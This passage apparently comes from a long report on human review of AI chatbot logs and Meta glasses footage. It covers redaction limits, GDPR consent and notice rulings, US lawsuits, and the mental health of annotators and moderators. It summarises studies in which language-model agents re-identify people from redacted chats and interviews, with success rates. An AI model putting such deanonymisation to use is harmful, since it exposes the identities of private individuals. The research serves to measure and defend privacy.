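Software that hides faces also works by detecting and masking. It searches each frame for faces, draws a box around each one and blurs the pixels inside, so any face it fails to detect stays visible. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* gives a former Meta employee's explanation for the failures that Sama's annotators described: the algorithms sometimes miss faces, particularly in difficult lighting. Faces turned away, partly covered or blurred by motion are also hard to detect, and a head-worn camera moves a lot.

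The detector can miss a face in any frame of a video. A one-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. If the detector found a face in 99 per cent of them, the face would still be visible in the other 18, and a reviewer could pause on any of those. Software can follow a face from one frame to the next and fill short gaps, but this helps less when the light stays bad for several seconds.

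Blurring faces also leaves the person's voice, body and tattoos, along with the room and any letters on the table. Anyone who knows the household could recognise it without seeing a face. Masking these things too might make the review pointless. For example, when a wearer asks the glasses to translate a letter, a reviewer cannot check the translation without reading the letter.

### What people disclose besides their names

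Research on donated chats suggests that even a perfect filter for names and numbers would miss most of what people reveal. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examines complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 1.24 million messages and found personal information in 34.5 per cent of them. Of those messages, a quarter were about work or education, 19 per cent about lifestyle and habits, and 12 per cent about mood or personality. Only 2 per cent fell under personal identifiers, and another 2 per cent under account credentials. A filter would also catch some of the 11 per cent about location.

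Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched donated conversations from the same project for health information. They found it in 21 per cent of 179,057 conversations, counting everyday matters such as diet and sleep. In 3.6 per cent, the language model classifying the conversations rated the privacy risk as high or extreme, for example because of a stigmatised condition or a precise location. The project had already used software to mask names, places and phone numbers, so these counts directly measure the health information that one redaction system left behind.

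The donors came from the crowdwork platform Clickworker. About two-thirds were men and three-quarters were under 35, so the percentages may not hold for other users. These figures are still better evidence than a contractor's recollection, because the researchers could count across whole histories.

Readers can also infer things that a user never stated. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to guess age, gender and country from the rest. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Some guesses were easy, since a history in Portuguese suggests Brazil. The model also relied on stereotypes. It classified half of the women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and it did not correctly guess the age of anyone 45 or over. A reviewer who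 guesses at a user's identity might well make similar mistakes, and usually sees much less than a full history.

### Identifying people from text without names

Someone's gender and country are far from enough to identify them. But language models can now identify some people from text that doesn't name them, if it describes enough of their lives.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed directly identifying details from a summary of each user's posts and gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67 per cent) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users were easier to identify than most because they were not trying to hide who they were.

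The same team used the agent to try to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic published, in which the scientists had discussed their past research. The researchers judged that the agent identified nine of them, but had no list of names to check this against.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided that problem by using a language model to write 822 interviews, each based on a real person whose identity they knew. These people had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a public web page. The best models named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. Three models that anyone can download did so in 15 to 28 per cent without searching the web.

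Wen and Li masked names and similar details in 143 interviews with Presidio, a standard redaction tool. At least one model could still identify the person in 85 per cent of the interviews. The masking had changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, because much of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a span of years. Wen and Li also trained a small model to find those phrases. Redacting them cut the average success rate to 35 per cent, compared with 62 per cent after ordinary masking and 75 per cent with no masking.

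The 85 per cent does not apply to ordinary chats, because all 143 interviews were ones that at least one model had already solved, and every subject had a public presence online. Wen and Li searched for the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found 43 matches they considered verified, or 3.4 per cent. A typical chat probably contains less information about its writer than an interview about their work does, so the rate for single chats is presumably lower still, though a memory summary would raise it.

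These experiments show what is possible, but most reviewers have little reason to look a user up. A leak would be more dangerous. The people in the robot vacuum pictures were partly protected because few strangers would have spent hours working out who they were. Trying to identify someone from text may now cost only a few dollars.

### What reviewers lose when companies redact more

A company can set Privacy Filter to mask more text, but this also removes more of what a reviewer needs. OpenAI's announcement includes an example of this, probably unintentionally. In a sample email, the filter masks the sender's name and phone number, but also a product's launch date. The date identifies nobody, but without it a reviewer could not check whether a summary of the email gave the right date.

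Redaction would cause the same problem with the piano tuner's message. If the filter hid the disease, the reviewer could still judge whether the reply was kind and clearly written, but not whether it was right to suggest telling customers soon. Huntington's gets worse over many years, and that affects the advice. How much to mask should therefore depend on the task. For example, someone who only checks for emojis and flattery does not need to know the user's town.

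Software can also replace a detail with a false one of the same type, for example another small town in place of Eastmere. The message still reads naturally, and nobody can see where the original details were. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a small trial in which Claude tried to recover the original details. It recovered none from 100 messages with false details and 1.5 per cent of those from messages with visible placeholders.

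Wen and Li had less success when they replaced facts about the interviewees with false details. The average identification rate fell from 75 to 34 per cent, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also mislead reviewers. If the software changes the town but the chatbot's reply still describes bus routes in the real one, a good answer looks wrong.

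### Alternatives to reading real chats

A company may be able to learn what people use its chatbot for without anyone reading individual chats. A model can summarise each conversation, group similar summaries and show staff only a description of each group, leaving out groups with too few people. Staff might learn that many users ask how to tell others about an illness, without seeing the piano tuner's message.

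Group summaries work for counting and spotting trends, but they cannot produce a preference label, because a reviewer has to see a particular reply to judge it. Staff also have to trust the summaries. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory feature, which condenses chats about a single user, sometimes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. A group summary could distort what people wrote in a similar way, and staff would notice only by checking it against the original chats.

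Another option is to pay people who agree to let others read their chats. Zaman and Garimella's donors gave informed consent and received more than the local minimum wage for the time they spent. One advantage of using existing histories is that people wrote the messages before they knew about the study. Testers who start new chats for a company know that someone will read them, so they will probably leave out the embarrassing questions on which a chatbot most needs checking. However, a user's consent doesn't cover a sister or colleague whose problems the user describes.

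People who agree to share their conversations may not foresee what they will reveal. WildChat is a public collection of chatbot conversations from users who agreed to publication. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that some of them still shared sensitive information, and that researchers found some of it in the collection after automated anonymisation.

Synthetic chats, which a model writes, need not involve any real user, but they protect privacy only if their source material does. When Wen and Li asked 30 people to tell 50 of their artificial interviews from 50 real ones, the answers were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But the artificial interviews drew on facts about real people, and other models could identify many of those people from them.

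Companies can use synthetic chats to test for known problems, such as a chatbot responding tactlessly to a frightening diagnosis. Synthetic chats are much less useful for finding new problems, because the model that writes them can only imitate the kinds of user it has learned about or that its instructions describe.

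## Consent, notice and data protection law

No filter removes everything private, so companies also defend human review by saying that users agreed to it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The company's terms disclosed that people might review the data.
2. Users could understand from the terms what this meant.
3. Users had a real choice.
4. Their agreement covered whatever reviewers saw, including sensitive details and other people.

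If any of these is false for a given chat or clip, the user did not agree to having it reviewed, though the company may have another legal ground for doing so.

### What the terms disclose

Google is the most direct of the four companies compared here, because its notice about human review appears inside Gemini. Anthropic mentions people judging responses in its notice on model training. OpenAI's wording about outside providers is vaguer. A lawyer could fairly call it disclosure, but a user might think a "provider" is a company that rents out servers.

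Meta maintains that its privacy notice discloses that people may review footage from its glasses, according to *Eyes Wide Open?* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The firm warns other businesses that regulators are unlikely to be satisfied by such a disclosure if it is buried in long terms of service.

Advertising can also undermine what the terms disclose. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that users suing Meta in California allege it marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. Meta disputes the allegations. If they are true, the slogan gave buyers who relied on it a reason not to look for the clause about reviewers.

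So the first premise is mostly true, in the limited sense that a determined reader could have found some mention of reviewers or providers.

### Whether users could understand

Cox and the worker quoted in the Project Lily report both think most ChatGPT users probably don't realise that people may read their conversations, but a survey of users would be better evidence.

Meta's spokesperson told Hong that the company's review of data from the glasses "works the same way as many other companies". That may well be accurate, and someone who followed the 2019 reports on voice assistants could have guessed it. But people who haven't heard of the practice don't learn about it just because it is common in the industry.

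Even users who know that reviewers exist may misjudge what those reviewers see. Someone might accept that a stranger could read their question about a rash, but not suspect that Project Lily's reviewers also get a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. A notice that gave users a fair idea of this would need to be something like, "People at outside companies may read this chat, along with a summary of things you have told ChatGPT before," which is short enough to show on a phone screen.

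### Whether users had a choice

The settings differ in what happens to a user who does nothing, and each has gaps.

| Company | How the choice works on a personal account | What the setting does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chats may go to model improvement unless the user opts out | Staff opening content to investigate abuse |
| Anthropic | The user allows or refuses training | Review of chats that a safety check flags |
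| Google | Keep activity permits review unless the user switches it off | Safety review, and review of chats sent with feedback |
| Meta's glasses | A setting called "Store visual data from AI experiences" controls storage, review and training | The filming of bystanders, who never see the setting |

People tend to keep default settings. In 2019 the EU's highest court held, in a case about website cookies, that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent. By that standard, a ChatGPT user who has never opened the settings page has not consented to any of its default settings.

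Anthropic asks users whether it may train on their data, which is better than not asking. But when it first asked existing users, in August 2025, the pop-up showed the switch already turned on, below a large "Accept" button, so anyone who pressed the button without reading the screen closely agreed to training. Leaving the switch off by default would have been better.

A choice is also less meaningful if the user cannot reverse it. A Gemini user who learns about human review and deletes a chat may be too late, because Google keeps chats that people have already reviewed. Wearers of Meta's glasses may have had no usable choice in February 2026.

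A proposed class action in California federal court alleges that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users "without valid consent" and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. In the EU, when an online service relies on consent to use a child's data, a parent must give or approve that consent if the child is under the age limit, which each member state sets between 13 and 16.

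### Sensitive details and other people

The piano tuner with Huntington's disease cannot get advice on telling customers about the illness without mentioning it. A company could argue that the tuner chose to type the diagnosis and so accepted the risk, particularly as OpenAI and Google both warn people about what they enter. That argument has some merit for a user who saw the warning, but following the warning would mean the tuner giving up the help.

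The argument that people agreed to have their data reviewed fails completely for those who never used the product, such as a relative described in a chat or the wife in the bedroom clip. The amended complaint against Meta argues that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded cannot have agreed to people overseas viewing the footage, because Meta has made no effort to tell bystanders about this or ask them.

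The most serious reports concern filming in bathrooms and bedrooms. Meta might point out that people in public places are filmed all the time without being asked, and that this is lawful in many countries, but that argument does not apply to private rooms.

On this evidence, "users agreed" is a fair defence when a Gemini user has read the notice, left the setting on and asked about something of their own that isn't sensitive. The defence gets weaker with each of these conditions that isn't met.

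### Lawful bases under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the company or its reviewers are. It allows a company to use personal data only on one of six lawful bases, including consent. Consent must be informed, specific, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

For model training in Europe, OpenAI and Meta rely mainly on a different basis, called legitimate interests, so their legal case there doesn't depend on the argument that users agreed. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators sit together, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can support the development of AI models. A company has to pass three tests, which would apply to Project Lily roughly as follows:

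- **Purpose.** The company needs a lawful and real interest. Making ChatGPT less condescending and less flattering almost certainly qualifies.
- **Necessity.** No less intrusive method would do the job reasonably well. OpenAI would have to explain why it could not use chats from paid volunteers, or why a reviewer who is judging tone needs to know where the user lives.
- **Balance.** The users' interests must not outweigh the company's. Regulators consider what users could reasonably expect, so a vague notice harms the company here too.

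The second test looks the hardest for OpenAI to meet. Volunteers' self-consciousness is a decent reason to use real chats, but a much weaker reason to show the reviewer the memory summary every time. Users also have a right to object to processing on this legal basis, and an opt-out setting is one way to honour that right.

A company needs more than legitimate interests to use what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation. It must also meet a specific exception, and the obvious one for a private chat is the user's explicit consent. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together as a block, this rule covers the whole block if even one sensitive item can't be separated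 from the rest.

Chatbot logs are a mixed set of this kind, since people often mention their health in them. Companies can reply that they are not looking for diagnoses and that they try to filter out personal details. But OpenAI's public filter has no label for illness, so under the Court's reasoning a company would probably need explicit consent before a reviewer could read the piano tuner's message. No European court has yet applied the rule to human review of chats.

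### The duty to inform

When a company collects data from people, it must tell them what will happen to the data, whatever lawful basis it uses. This includes the purposes, how long the company will keep the data, and "the recipients or categories of recipients". A vendor is a recipient even when it works under the AI company's instructions.

The word "categories" lets companies avoid naming recipients, so OpenAI can write "service providers" without saying which ones. Nothing in the list expressly requires a company to say that the recipient's staff will read the data. A regulator would have to base that requirement on the GDPR's general demands for fairness, transparency and plain language. This is a good argument, because most people care more about whether a person or a machine reads their confession of infidelity than about which company owns the server.

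In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a person who formally requests access to their data is generally entitled to the names of the recipients. A ChatGPT user in Lyon could therefore ask which vendors received their chats, and OpenAI would need a good reason to give only a category of recipient.

### EDPS v SRB

Companies often respond to reports about human review by saying that the reviewers don't see usernames. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much this matters legally in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (September 2025).

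The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It collected 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte for assessment. Each comment had a random code in place of the writer's name. Only the SRB could match the codes to people, using a database that Deloitte had no access to.

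Some people who had commented complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court then annulled his decision, partly because he had not checked whether Deloitte could identify anybody. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment.

The Court held that the duty to inform depends on the position of the body collecting the data, at the time of collection. The SRB knew who had written each comment, so it had to tell people about Deloitte beforehand, even if the comments were not personal data for Deloitte afterwards. One purpose of the duty is to let people decide whether to hand over their data. The Court added that consent is valid only if people first received the information they were due.

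OpenAI knows which account wrote a prompt, just as the SRB knew who wrote a comment, so it cannot excuse a missing notice by saying that its reviewers see no usernames. Constantin draws this conclusion about Project Lily, but goes a little too far in writing that Europe has settled "the part that matters". The SRB's statement had left Deloitte out altogether, so the Court did not have to decide how plainly a notice must explain that people will read the data. OpenAI's policies, by contrast, do mention service providers.

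The Court also rejected the Supervisor's view that coded data is personal data for everyone who holds it. For Deloitte, the comments might not have been personal data, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers by other means, such as cross-checking the comments with other information. Identification does not count as a realistic possibility if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and work.

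Many chats would fail the second condition. A reviewer could find the piano tuner with a search engine, so the message is personal data for the vendor as well, even without a username. A request for a pasta recipe might not be personal data. The Court requires companies to take current technology into account, so more chats will probably count as personal data for vendors as AI gets better at identifying people from text. Video that retains a face or voice is even more clearly personal data.

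Lawyers interpret the ruling differently. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) calls it good news for innovative uses of data such as training AI models, while heise online's *ECJ strengthens data protection* treats it as a victory for the Supervisor. Both are partly right, because the ruling may free some recipients from the GDPR but leaves the company that collected the data fully bound by it.

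The Court left two questions about contractors open. It found that it did not need to address the Supervisor's argument that Deloitte's contract with the SRB made it unnecessary to examine separately whether Deloitte could identify people. AI vendors are in the same position as Deloitte, because they handle data under a client's contract and on the client's instructions. The Court also did not decide whether Deloitte could actually have identified anyone, and it sent another part of the case back to the lower court.

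The ruling does not protect a vendor that passes coded data to somebody who can identify the people in it. The data is then personal for that transfer and for any later use. This could apply when a vendor's worker posts an unnamed image in an online group, as happened with the robot vacuum pictures.

### The proposed change to "personal data"

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot realistically identify the person, even if another organisation can. Nor would it become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

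The first half closely follows the Court. The second is harder to reconcile with the Court's reasoning about later transfers, and a vendor could use it to argue that it has no obligations to users when it passes their chats on. The proposal would help AI companies themselves much less, since they can usually match a chat to an account. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the Supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition. In June 2026 the law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), still described the Omnibus as a framework whose results had yet to emerge. A separate part of the package, on the AI Act, became law in July.

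### Contracts with vendors and transfers abroad

If a vendor handles personal data as a processor, the GDPR requires a written contract with the client. The vendor must act only on the client's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, keep the data secure, submit to audits, and delete or return the data when the work ends. It needs the client's permission before it brings in another firm, and that firm must accept the same duties. A vendor that uses the data for its own purposes, such as building a product, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful basis.

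These rules suit an office in Nairobi with locked doors better than a crowdwork platform whose contractors work at home on their own laptops. The platform can forbid screenshots, but it will struggle to detect a contractor photographing the screen with a phone. European regulators also expect a controller to be able to name every firm in the chain, so the client is supposed to know which firm a reviewer works for, even though the reviewer may know only a code name and "the client".

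Sending data outside the European Economic Area requires a further safeguard, and letting someone in Nairobi view a file stored in Dublin counts as sending it. The simplest safeguard is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Kenya does not have one. Msafiri reports in *Kassait wins global privacy award* that the two sides are making progress, and that a deal would bring Kenya closer to being the first African country with a mutual arrangement of this kind. Until then, companies mostly rely on standard contract clauses approved by the Commission, and must check that local law does not prevent the clauses from protecting the data.

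An adequacy decision would make it easier to send European data to Kenyan reviewers, but the company would still need a lawful basis for the review and an adequate notice. The decision might also remove one of the few points at which a European company has to examine what happens to data in Nairobi.

### Italy's annulled fine

Articles about Project Lily have cited a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed on OpenAI in November 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a civil court, annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, before Constantin cited it that September.

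The Garante fined OpenAI after accusing it of failing to report a data breach, training models without having identified a lawful basis, giving users inadequate information, having no age checks, and not running a public information campaign that the authority had ordered. None of these complaints was about people reading chats, but the two about lawful basis and user information would also matter for human review. The court did not examine any of the five complaints, so nobody can cite its judgment as clearing or condemning OpenAI.

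The court decided only that the Garante was the wrong authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator in that country. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its case but nine months before it imposed the fine. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's regulator at that point, as other national authorities had done.

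The Garante had sent Ireland the violations it thought were still going on and kept those it considered finished. The court rejected this division because a regulator would then have to examine the substance of a violation to find out whether it had the power to do so.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that the court never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If Ireland can't, no regulator can, and a company could escape a fine by opening an office shortly before the decision. The commentary's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no EU base that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. ADVANT Nctm is less worried and presumes that Ireland will take up the complaints. The court's rule is simple to apply, but the objection identifies a gap in the court's reasoning, which the commentary suggests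 the Court of Justice may have to fill.

This gap does not affect Project Lily. Ireland's regulator would lead any EU case about the project, because reports of it date from 2026, two years after Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary.

The Garante could challenge the judgment before Italy's highest court, but only on points of law. No challenge had been reported by early December 2026, and in June ADVANT Nctm described the Italian case as closed "for now". According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe concerning generative AI. Regulators have therefore given no authoritative answer to most of the questions in this section.

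### Enquiries in Britain, Kenya and South Africa

Meta's glasses have attracted more attention from regulators than ChatGPT has. After the Swedish newspapers' investigation, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office called the allegations "concerning" and said it was writing to ask Meta how it meets its duties under British data protection law. The office also said that providers "must clearly explain what data is collected and how it is used". This was an early step, and the office had not found that Meta broke the law.

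Stephenson Harwood adds that Italy's Garante had earlier sent Meta formal questions about the glasses. The campaign group noyb argues that people may not realise the camera is on, and that companies should need explicit consent to train AI on the data.

On 6 March 2026 a group called The Oversight Lab petitioned Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner to investigate Ray-Ban Meta glasses, citing concerns about mass surveillance, recording without consent and possible unlawful use of Kenyans' data to train Meta's AI. More than 150 organisations and individuals backed the call. The regulator replied on 31 March that it had already begun an investigation and would publish the findings, according to The Standard's *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses*.

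Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR. It requires a lawful basis, notice to the people concerned and safeguards for transfers. It also applies to companies established in Kenya that process personal data there, wherever the people in the data live. The regulator could therefore examine what Sama did with a clip from a bedroom in Sweden, as well as what the glasses record on a street in Nairobi. The regulator would find it harder to enforce an order against Meta in California than against Sama in Nairobi, so Sama could bear most of the consequences for a system that Meta designed.

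Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *Meta met Information Regulator over its camera glasses* that South Africa's Information Regulator, which met Meta about the glasses in September 2026, says no single law regulates such devices.

### Lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. Users who object to human review usually sue under state privacy and consumer protection laws or under wiretapping laws, and companies often answer that the users consented. Users and companies are therefore likely to argue over the four premises in American courts before a European regulator rules on them.

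Owners of Meta's glasses sued the company in federal court in California in March 2026. On 31 August their lawyers filed an amended complaint that extends the case to people whom the glasses recorded without their knowledge. The lawyers allege that Meta's privacy marketing concealed the human review of recordings, and that workers in Kenya could see identifiable faces despite Meta's filters. Meta says it will fight the claims. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

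The bystanders could have a better case on consent than the owners, because Meta can't point to any terms the bystanders accepted. But they may find it harder to prove that they were affected. An owner can show a receipt and an account, while a bystander would have to learn that a particular pair of glasses had filmed them and that Meta had kept the footage.

The two ChatGPT users suing OpenAI filed their proposed class action in September 2026, soon after Cox's report. According to Law360, they allege that OpenAI misled users about the privacy of their conversations and that "strangers" at outside companies review chats without consent. The class action is "proposed" because no judge has yet agreed to let the two represent other users.

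Earlier cases over home devices mostly ended in settlements, which leave the legal questions undecided:

- **Siri.** Apple agreed in early 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a class action over accidental recordings, which included claims that it had disclosed them to contractors. It denied wrongdoing. Owners could claim up to $20 a device.
- **Alexa.** Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over US government claims that it had kept children's voice recordings too long and had failed to honour parents' requests to delete them. The claims concerned storage more than listening. In July 2025 a judge in Seattle allowed a separate privacy suit by Alexa users to go ahead as a class action.
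- **Ring.** Amazon's home camera company agreed in 2023 to pay $5.8 million. The Federal Trade Commission had alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and that for years it had not properly told customers or obtained their consent when people reviewed videos to train its software.

The Ring case is the closest precedent for Project Lily and the glasses. In its complaint, the Commission did not accept that a general phrase about "product improvement and development" in the terms of service was adequate notice that people would watch the recordings. Ring settled, so no judge ruled on that view, but the complaint shows how one American regulator has treated the kind of wording that AI companies still use.

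## Psychological injury from reviewing disturbing material

People who review disturbing material risk their own health. About a quarter of respondents in one survey of content moderators, and about a third in another, reported moderate-to-severe psychological distress. It is unclear how much of this distress the work causes, and hardly any research covers people who review disturbing material to train or test AI.

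*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few very recent studies that tried to measure or improve reviewers' wellbeing, and little agreement on what such studies should measure. Two surveys can therefore report very different rates of psychological harm because one counted probable psychiatric disorders and the other counted short-term distress.

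### Four kinds of harm

A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires exposure to a traumatic event, followed by symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and heightened alertness. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual published in 2013, also counts repeated or extreme exposure to disturbing details of other people's trauma. Exposure through screens and pictures counts only if it is part of the person's work. Under the manual, a psychiatrist could therefore diagnose PTSD in a moderator who watches videos of killings all week, but not in someone who watched the same videos outside work.

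The most reliable way to diagnose PTSD is a clinical interview, in which a trained assessor asks about each symptom and what set it off. Most surveys use a questionnaire instead and count everyone who scores above a cut-off as a probable case.

Secondary traumatic stress has much the same symptoms as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but the term refers only to trauma from other people's suffering. It is not a separate diagnosis, and a moderator with severe symptoms could have both. Researchers often measure it with the Professional Quality of Life scale, which includes ten statements about secondary traumatic stress, such as feeling "on edge" because of one's work. Scores range from 10 to 50, and a score of 22 or less is low. Some researchers also measure vicarious trauma, a change in how people see themselves and the world, such as coming to believe that most people can't be trusted.

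Burnout is exhaustion and hopelessness caused by the demands of a job. People who don't review disturbing material, such as those who outline pedestrians in images against a timer, can also burn out. The same scale measures burnout with ten other statements, including one about a workload that seems endless.

Moral injury is guilt or shame after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates a person's deepest moral beliefs. It could have affected the Amazon reviewers who thought they had overheard a sexual assault and were told that it was not the company's job to interfere. Psychologists have developed questionnaires to measure moral injury, mainly in soldiers, but none of the surveys described below used one. The evidence that reviewers suffer from it comes from interviews.

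One experience can cause several of these. Suppose a chat rater reads a message from a teenager who is planning suicide, and has no way to reach them. Nightmares about the message would suggest secondary traumatic stress, while guilt about having moved on to the next task would suggest moral injury. If the rater mostly dreads the daily quota, burnout is more likely.

### Sama's text labelling for OpenAI

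The best-documented case of AI training exposing workers to disturbing material is Sama's work for OpenAI. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes this work, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. OpenAI wanted software that could detect toxic text in ChatGPT's replies and in future training data. The software had to learn from labelled examples, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

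About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three of them told Perrigo that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Workers would have had nearly eight minutes for each passage at 70 a shift, but only about two minutes at 250, which is feasible only if most passages were short.

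All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. Another, Richard Mathenge, spoke to TIME under his own name about the toll of classifying such text for months. These accounts are credible, but they come from a few of the three dozen workers, and those who suffered most may have been the most willing to talk to a reporter. Perrigo does not mention any medical assessment of the team.

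The workers and Sama also disagreed about counselling. All four interviewees said sessions were unhelpful and rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that exposure was limited and that workers could refuse any task without penalty.

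However, refusing would probably have cost them money. The most junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. Anyone who depended on that bonus had a strong reason to keep reading. When the project ended, most of the team moved to other work and lost the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the project "was a way to provide for our families".

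Sama had begun a second project for OpenAI in February 2022, collecting violent and sexual images. It delivered 1,400 images, some of which a billing document classed as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted images in that category and had not opened them, and blamed a miscommunication. Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early, citing the request for illegal images. Employees told Perrigo that managers had instead blamed bad publicity over Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

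### Later annotators, raters and adversarial testers

Reports of similar exposure have continued. Some annotators spend whole days on crime scene photographs, partly to teach models how to write autopsy reports, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity list the lack of mental health protections among the problems data workers face. These reports establish that the exposure happens, but do not measure how many people it harms.

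Chat raters may be the least studied group. No published study seems to have measured their health separately from that of other reviewers.

There is slightly more research on red-teamers, who test models adversarially. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue that this work is particularly risky because testers help to create the material. A tester might have to write as a white supremacist would, to see whether the model will produce racist propaganda, then report the result and start again. Pendse and colleagues compare this with research on war veterans, in which those who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than others, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen.

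The comparison is limited, because testers hurt nobody and know it. But in interviews and press articles, testers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. Two who wrote about their work in the Boston Globe expected to remember one "dead face" for far too long. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, reported feeling positive about their tasks in wellbeing questionnaires. The difference may come from what the testers had to imagine, how long they did it or who volunteered. None of this evidence shows how common serious harm is.

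### Two surveys of content moderators

Most of the statistics therefore come from content moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed the moderators at one international entertainment company, and 160 of about 200 took part, an unusually high share for this kind of research. An earlier survey by Spence's group, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited people through social media and asked them to share the link.

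Both surveys measured psychological distress with the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week on topics including anxiety, depression, trauma and risk of self-harm.

| | Earlier survey | Spence and DeMarco |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the CORE-10 | 188 | 160 |
| Largest group by location | Europe | Asia |
| Average age | 34 | 30 |
| Average time in the job | 52 months | 21 months |
| Healthy score | 6.9% | 24.4% |
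| Moderate-to-severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |
| High wellbeing | 7.7% | 13.5% |

The 24.4 per cent figure (39 people) comes from the results section of the 2025 study. The abstract gives "over a quarter" for distress and "a quarter" for low wellbeing, so the two figures may have been swapped. Pendse and colleagues cite the earlier survey as finding moderate-to-severe distress in 93.1 per cent of moderators, but that figure includes everyone who scored outside the healthy range.

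The 2025 survey is less vulnerable to self-selection than an open online survey, where people hurt by the job have more reason to respond and nobody can check that respondents are moderators. It covered a single company and had an 80 per cent response rate, which limits how much the missing answers could change the result. The true rate of serious distress would be between about 20 per cent, if none of the roughly 40 people who did not respond was seriously distressed, and about 40 per cent, if all of them were.

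Even the lower end looks high. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2 per cent of students had moderate-to-severe distress, and another in which the general population averaged 4.7 on the CORE-10. The moderators averaged 10.7. But neither comparison group matches the moderators in age, country or type of job, and a survey of call-centre workers might have produced a similar average. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support at the same company said their wellbeing had improved.

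#### Daily exposure

The company's moderators saw disturbing material less often than the public image of the job suggests. In total, 28.7 per cent said they saw something distressing every day, and 44 per cent said they did so less than once a month or never. The most common type was hate speech, which 77 per cent had seen, while 34 per cent had seen child sexual abuse material.

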